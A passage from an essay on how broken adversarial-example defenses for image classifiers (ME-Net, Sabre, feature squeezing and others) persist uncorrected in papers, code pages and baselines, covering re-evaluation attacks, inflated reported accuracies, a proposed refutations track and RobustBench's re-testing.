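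He checked four attacks and one defense in the code and found a significant flaw in each. He advised researchers not to evaluate defenses with DEEPSEC until someone had confirmed that the rest of the code was correct, and to disregard three of the paper's tables except as evidence about transfer attacks. He had also used the project's code repository to report the problem with the single-step attack. Fixing the code would help the software's users, but the conference paper would still contain the old numbers.

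DEEPSEC illustrates a weakness in rules that leave corrections to authors. Its results made a defense by Madry and colleagues look weaker, but they hadn't written the paper. Under ACM's policy, for instance, researchers in their position couldn't request a corrigendum. They could only publish a reply and hope that people who read the comparison would find it.

### What readers of the original papers see

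Carlini showed in 2019 that his attack could reduce the detection rate of the defense in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* to 0%. In July 2026, the paper's abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings still carried no notice of this. It reports that the detector catches 94% of adversarial examples from seven attacks and wrongly rejects 9.91% of ordinary images, compared with 55% and 23.3% for feature squeezing, an earlier detector.

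In November 2025, the front page of the code repository didn't mention Carlini's attack either. It described the work as a NeurIPS 2018 spotlight paper, announced a version for a second software framework, and included a request to cite the paper. The authors could have added a sentence about the attack without asking the conference, and people about to run the detector would have seen it.

The 94% may be an accurate measurement of the detector's performance against those seven attacks, which did not include Carlini's, whereas Sabre's 60% is a false measurement. But the authors could have tried Carlini's approach, which wasn't new. A short notice with a link would be more fitting than a retraction.

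Sabre's figures need more than that, because one of them can't be true. Carlini says he appealed to the S&P programme chairs but got no new information about the authors' latest fix. His is the only account of that appeal, and he doesn't say he asked for a retraction. The chairs may have had no way to make the authors release anything.

Several people he respects tried to talk him out of criticising the paper on his own blog, and he didn't expect the post to make him any friends. He thought that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could have broken the defense, and was surprised that so few tried. To encourage more attempts, he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense published at one of four leading security conferences and sent him the attack before he had published his own.

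### A proposed track for refutations

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could submit criticism of published papers, including their own. Reviewers would judge whether the criticism was rigorous, constructive and important. The original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link accepted critiques to the papers they criticise.

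Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that the existing outlets for criticism are too easy to ignore. Social media rewards people with many followers, and blog posts aren't independently reviewed. A public comment on OpenReview may not be enough even when the area chair agrees with it. In 2024, Schaeffer posted one on an ICLR 2025 submission that he accused of suppressing contrary evidence. By his account, the area chair decided to reject the paper but was overruled, and ICLR made it a spotlight. He and his colleagues acknowledge that each of their anecdotes probably has another side.

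To show what a submission could look like, they released a separate critique of a paper by Nguyen and colleagues that ICLR 2025 had chosen for a talk. They re-examined the paper's evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the central claim. This shows that critics can do such work after a conference, when they have more time than reviewers. It doesn't show how well the proposed review would work, because that depends on letting the original authors respond, and the description of the example doesn't include their reply.

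One objection is that conferences already publish important refutations, such as the study of the ICLR 2018 defenses, which appeared at ICML. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized work or have ties to it. But their own standard would favour critiques of influential papers, so a note that breaks one little-known defense might still be rejected, and that defense's readers would see no warning.

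Critics can also be wrong, as they were in the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Fort, one of the defense's authors, found the bug, although Schaeffer and colleagues write that the attackers discovered the errors. The case for involving the criticised authors is therefore stronger than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

NeurIPS didn't adopt the refutation track for 2026. Its 2026 formatting template has options for main, position, evaluation and dataset, creative AI, education and workshop papers, but none for refutations. The journal track it announced for 2026 is for presenting work that journals have already accepted. The closest option is a new main-track label, "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. NeurIPS says it expects the standard for these papers to be high, but a study that explains why a group of defenses failed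 might meet it. NeurIPS doesn't promise in its handbook to link such a study to the papers it criticises, so a reader of one of those papers could still miss it.

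## Broken defenses that remain in use as citations and baselines

Researchers who propose a defense must show that it improves on baselines. A broken defense looks as suitable a baseline as any other if neither its paper nor its code page mentions the break. The researchers may never come across the break, especially if it appeared in a paper whose title doesn't name the defense. They may then rerun the defense's original weak test and get the same result, or copy the old figure without testing anything.

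An author can reasonably cite a broken defense as part of the field's history or as a warning that an idea has failed. Presenting the defense as a working method misleads readers, as does listing its originally reported robust accuracy in a table as the figure to beat.

### ME-Net before and after its break

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a defense that deletes part of every image and then fills the gaps. The paper appeared at ICML in June 2019, although *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* dates it to December.

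ME-Net treats an image as a grid of numbers, drops pixels at random, and estimates the missing values from the rest. It can estimate them because photographs are repetitive, so a few patterns describe most of the grid. In an invented grid with the rows (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the second row is half the first. Suppose an attacker raises the last value from 0.3 to 0.33. If ME-Net drops that pixel, it fills in half of 0.6, which is 0.3, and this removes the attacker's change. If ME-Net keeps the pixel, the change may survive.

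Yang and colleagues tested ME-Net on CIFAR-10 by running PGD with BPDA for 1,000 steps at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. ME-Net alone kept 40.8% accuracy, adversarial training alone kept 45.0%, and the two combined kept 52.8%. They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, but both were less effective than PGD with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that these weren't the right adaptive attacks.

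The tests didn't properly account for ME-Net's randomness. ME-Net deletes different pixels each time it runs, so a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step, much as Zimmermann had done with Adv-BNN. A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on ME-Net with 1,000 test images, averaging 20 gradients at each step.

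| ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, without averaging | 35% | 50% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, with averaging | 15% | 32% |
| Croce and Hein, with averaging | 18.2% | 26.3% |

The rows cover more than one model. Yang and colleagues proposed several ways to fill the gaps, and their figures in the table come from the slowest. Tramèr and colleagues mainly tested the fastest, for which they could get trained models. They also trained the slowest version without adversarial training, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 13%. They didn't test that version with adversarial training because training it would have taken around ten years of processor time.

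The 32% accuracy under attack is the most damaging result. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

The idea behind ME-Net still had some merit. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and repair steps and attacked the network alone, they couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, which surprised them because it had never been trained on adversarial examples. A later author could fairly cite ME-Net as evidence that training on damaged and repaired images helps a little, but the 52.8% figure is no longer a valid baseline.

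Two surveys that discuss ME-Net show why the date of a citation matters. In November 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reported that ME-Net "successfully defends itself" against PGD with BPDA, which fairly described the evidence at the time. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* described the method in July 2020, five months after the defense was broken. It attributed the claimed benefit to the ME-Net paper, which is accurate but doesn't tell readers whether the claim held up.

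In July 2024, the code page for ME-Net still gave instructions for the original white-box test and did not mention that the defense had been broken, so anyone who followed them would have repeated the weak evaluation. The page does warn that one of its two attack programs succeeds less often than the other, so the choice of software can also change a baseline's score. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduced AttackBench, a benchmark that compares implementations of gradient attacks to find the ones most likely to expose a model's weaknesses.

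### Why Sabre's authors used it anyway

Diallo and Patras compared Sabre with ME-Net in 2024 without telling readers that ME-Net had been broken, although they knew it had. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* quotes their explanation that they chose ME-Net because it resembles Sabre and is highly robust "when evaluated as proposed in the original paper". They said they hadn't meant to suggest that it was secure.

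Including ME-Net makes sense because both defenses clean up an image before the model classifies it. But the evaluation proposed in the original paper had turned out to be inadequate. A sentence under the table giving the later figures would have prevented a misunderstanding.

Carlini objected that a paper shouldn't compare its defense with an insecure one without considering the attack that broke the insecure one, because the same attack will probably break the new defense. Diallo and Patras answered that AutoAttack had broken ME-Net and that they had run AutoAttack on Sabre. This was partly right, as Croce and Hein's results show, but Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net first, and Croce and Hein had adapted AutoAttack to average over ME-Net's randomness.

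Following Carlini's advice literally would not have fixed the Sabre evaluation, though. The attack that broke ME-Net combined BPDA with averaging, and the Sabre evaluation already included both. Its code used BPDA, and Diallo and Patras list a version of PGD that averages over randomness among their attacks. Copying the combination would have kept the misplaced BPDA that weakened Sabre's attack.

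Tramèr and colleagues had run a more useful check on ME-Net. They applied BPDA only to the repair step and used the real gradient of the deletion step, in case approximating it lost useful information. This made the attack slightly worse, so they went back to applying BPDA to both steps. The equivalent experiment on Sabre, running the attack without BPDA, would have exposed the bug. Authors who reuse a broken defense as a baseline therefore need to study how the attackers found the weakness as well as their final attack.

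### How a weak test distorts the gain

A defense paper's main result is often a difference, such as "8 points better than the previous method". Let n and b be the true robust accuracies of the new defense and the baseline, and let eₙ and e_b be the amounts by which the tests overestimate them. The paper then reports

(n + eₙ) − (b + e_b) = (n − b) + (eₙ − e_b)

The reported gain is correct only if both overestimates are the same size. The numbers in the following table are invented.

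| Invented example | Accuracy under a weak attack | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old defense, already broken | 50% | 10% |
| New defense | 60% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 46% | 44% |

If a paper tests all three defenses with the weak attack, its new defense appears to be 10 points better than the old one and 14 points better than adversarial training. In fact, it is 5 points better than the old defense, which barely works, and 29 points worse than adversarial training. Correcting only the old defense's figure wouldn't help much, because the new defense would then appear to be 50 points better than the old one.

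An inflated baseline can also hurt careful researchers. Suppose an old defense's paper reports 50% accuracy under attack, but the best attack reduces it to 10%. Another team develops a defense that keeps 48% accuracy under the best attack, and compares it with the published 50%. The new defense looks 2 points worse when it is 38 points better, and reviewers may reject it for failing to beat the baseline.

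*ME-Net* shows that a paper can report its baselines accurately and still overstate its gain over them. For two earlier defenses that alter the image before classifying it, Yang and colleagues used the low accuracies under attack that Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018, not the original claims. The better of the two, PixelDefend, had 9.0%, so ME-Net appeared to be almost 32 points ahead at 40.8%. But other researchers had already attacked PixelDefend, while only Yang and colleagues had tested ME-Net. Croce and Hein later measured ME-Net at 18.2%, which reduces its lead to about 9 points.

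### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi introduced feature squeezing in 2017. It simplifies an image, for example by rounding its pixel values, and rejects the image if this changes the model's answer too much. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* used it as the baseline, and in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 2 called feature squeezing "a state-of-the-art technique".

When the conference met in December 2018, BPDA had been public for ten months. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that BPDA could reduce the accuracy of feature squeezing and several similar defenses to nearly zero, and they credited this finding to Athalye and colleagues. But Athalye and colleagues examined defenses from ICLR 2018, and feature squeezing had appeared elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' table comparing such defenses also has no figure for feature squeezing. Their remark shows only that they considered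 feature squeezing broken by 2019.

A weak defense can still be a useful baseline if the new defense contains it. For instance, the rounding in Sabre's second release is a form of feature squeezing. Carlini's attack on that release succeeded 21% of the time, while Xu, Evans and Qi had reported 13% against rounding alone. He concluded that Sabre with rounding was worse than rounding by itself.

Those two figures come from different attacks, seven years apart, so the 8-point difference may only mean that his attack was better. His other experiment is more convincing. When he changed the setting so that the code rounded pixels to the nearest tenth instead of to black or white, the attack succeeded every time. The black-and-white rounding had provided the protection, and the rest of Sabre added nothing that his attack couldn't overcome. If the original comparison had included a row for feature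 squeezing, a reviewer might have asked what Sabre's other components contributed.

### Sound baselines implemented badly

New defenses are usually compared with adversarial training, whose results are well established. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the MNIST model by Madry and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and measured 88.50% accuracy, about a point below the published 89.62%. The Sabre paper reported that attacks on an adversarially trained model succeeded more than 70% of the time at this budget (less than 30% accuracy), but Carlini gives the correct success rate as 11%. The error made Sabre's lead over adversarial training at least 59 points too large, apart from any error in Sabre's own accuracy.

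ME-Net's published accuracy was too high because the attack was weak, whereas the adversarially trained model in the Sabre paper scored too low because it was a poor version of the method. Retesting with a stronger attack would correct ME-Net's figure but lower the adversarially trained model's score further. Correcting that score would require training a proper model.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had used a publicly available implementation and trained with a 7-step attack, whereas the well-known result comes from training with 40 steps. That could explain much of the gap. At the usual MNIST step size of 0.01, seven steps can move a pixel by at most 0.07 from where the attack starts, less than a quarter of the budget. If Diallo and Patras kept that step size, they trained their model against much weaker attacks than those used to test it.

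Giving every method the same short training attack is a legitimate way to compare them using similar amounts of compute. But the paper then needs to label the comparison that way and print the standard result next to it, or readers will think they are seeing the best that adversarial training can do. Yang and colleagues handled this better. They trained with seven attack steps on CIFAR-10 but followed Madry and colleagues in using 40 on MNIST.

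Carlini thought qualified reviewers should have known the correct number. A reviewer who didn't know it could have looked it up in the original paper and asked about the difference. Smaller errors, such as the poorly tuned baseline for Adv-BNN, are harder to notice.

### How misleading a copied figure can be

Researchers who take baseline figures straight from published papers may overstate how robust those defenses are. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers, and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They also tested nine cases with randomised models, including ME-Net, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven.

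The highest published accuracy figures were often the least reliable. Of the 25 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five with the highest published accuracy came from four papers, which proposed adversarial interpolation training, bilateral adversarial training, feature scattering, and adversarial training with additional unlabelled images.

| Model | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
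|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, one model | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another model | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Four of the five turned out to be less robust than the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues. Of the other 24 models in the comparison, 16 had a higher published accuracy than that model, but only nine of them still beat it under AutoAttack. A researcher who chose the defense with the highest published accuracy as a baseline would probably have chosen one that was less robust than reported.

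These models aren't a random sample of defenses, because Croce and Hein needed the trained models or the code, and several authors didn't reply or couldn't provide either. Some of the original figures come from only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but can't explain drops of 20 to 40 points.

### What citation counts leave out

Citation counts don't show whether researchers still trust a broken defense, because its critics cite it too. Six works discussed in this section cite ME-Net, and three of them come from researchers who had shown or pointed out that it was weak. Tramèr and colleagues cite it because they broke it, Croce and Hein because they re-tested it, and Carlini because he objected to its use as a baseline. Two surveys describe it, one before the break and one after. Only Diallo and Patras used it as a baseline without mentioning the break.

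Comparing a defense's citation count with that of the paper that broke it doesn't solve the problem. The paper that broke ME-Net also broke twelve other defenses and teaches a method, so most people who cite it may have no interest in ME-Net. Yearly counts are also hard to interpret, because a paper published a few months after a break may have been submitted before the break appeared.

A better study would draw a random sample of papers published at least a year after the break and examine the sentences that cite the defense. For each paper that uses it as a baseline, the study would record where the figure came from, which attack produced it, and whether the paper mentions the break. If 20 papers in a sample of 100 printed the old figure without a warning, the true share would probably be between about 12% and 28%. The sample would still miss researchers who tried the broken defense, found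 that it didn't work and never wrote about it.

### Re-testing at RobustBench

Readers could avoid many of these mistakes if they could look up each defense's current robustness figure. An earlier website, RobustML, collected robustness claims and other researchers' attacks on them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) valued the site but found that people didn't submit attacks often enough to keep it up to date. Their own leaderboard, RobustBench, therefore runs its own AutoAttack evaluation of every defense it accepts.

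Authors who want a defense listed on RobustBench must have a public paper and share the trained model. They can get a temporary entry without sharing the model if they run AutoAttack themselves, but RobustBench marks the result as unverified and may remove it later. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks. If one lowers a model's accuracy further, RobustBench shows the lower figure in a separate column for the best known result.

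The organisers also look for signs that AutoAttack has failed. Square Attack is the only one of its four attacks that doesn't use gradients. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% after the others have finished, the software prints a warning and RobustBench flags the entry as potentially unreliable. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of k-Winners-Take-All. One of the gradient attacks failed to fool its model on any image. All four attacks together reduced accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All model to almost zero, so even a re-tested figure can be too high.

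Failed defenses can stay on a leaderboard with their new scores. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed k-Winners-Take-All at 18.50% robust accuracy and two other defenses from leading conferences at 0.28% and 0.26%, just above an undefended model at 0%. Anyone looking for a baseline could see that these were poor choices. RobustBench also offers trained models for download, which reduces the risk of implementing a good method badly.

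Readers can also use the leaderboard to spot outdated baselines. Carlini complained that the Sabre paper left out every improvement on adversarial training since 2018. In Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models, the best CIFAR-10 model from 2023 has 71.07% robust accuracy, while the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues has 44.04% under AutoAttack. The newer model uses a different network, so the gap isn't due to training methods alone, but a defense that beats only the 2018 model can hardly be called the best available.

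RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with a random component, and models that run an optimisation procedure before producing an output. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. They would rather leave a defense out than publish an inflated figure for it. As a result, a reader can't tell whether a missing defense is broken, untested or ineligible.

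The rule on randomness excludes ME-Net and Adv-BNN, so researchers considering ME-Net as a baseline have to find its re-tested accuracy elsewhere. Croce and Hein published it, but their results table lists the defense only as "Yang et al., 2019". The third release of Sabre would have failed the rule on gradients because its rounding made the gradients zero.
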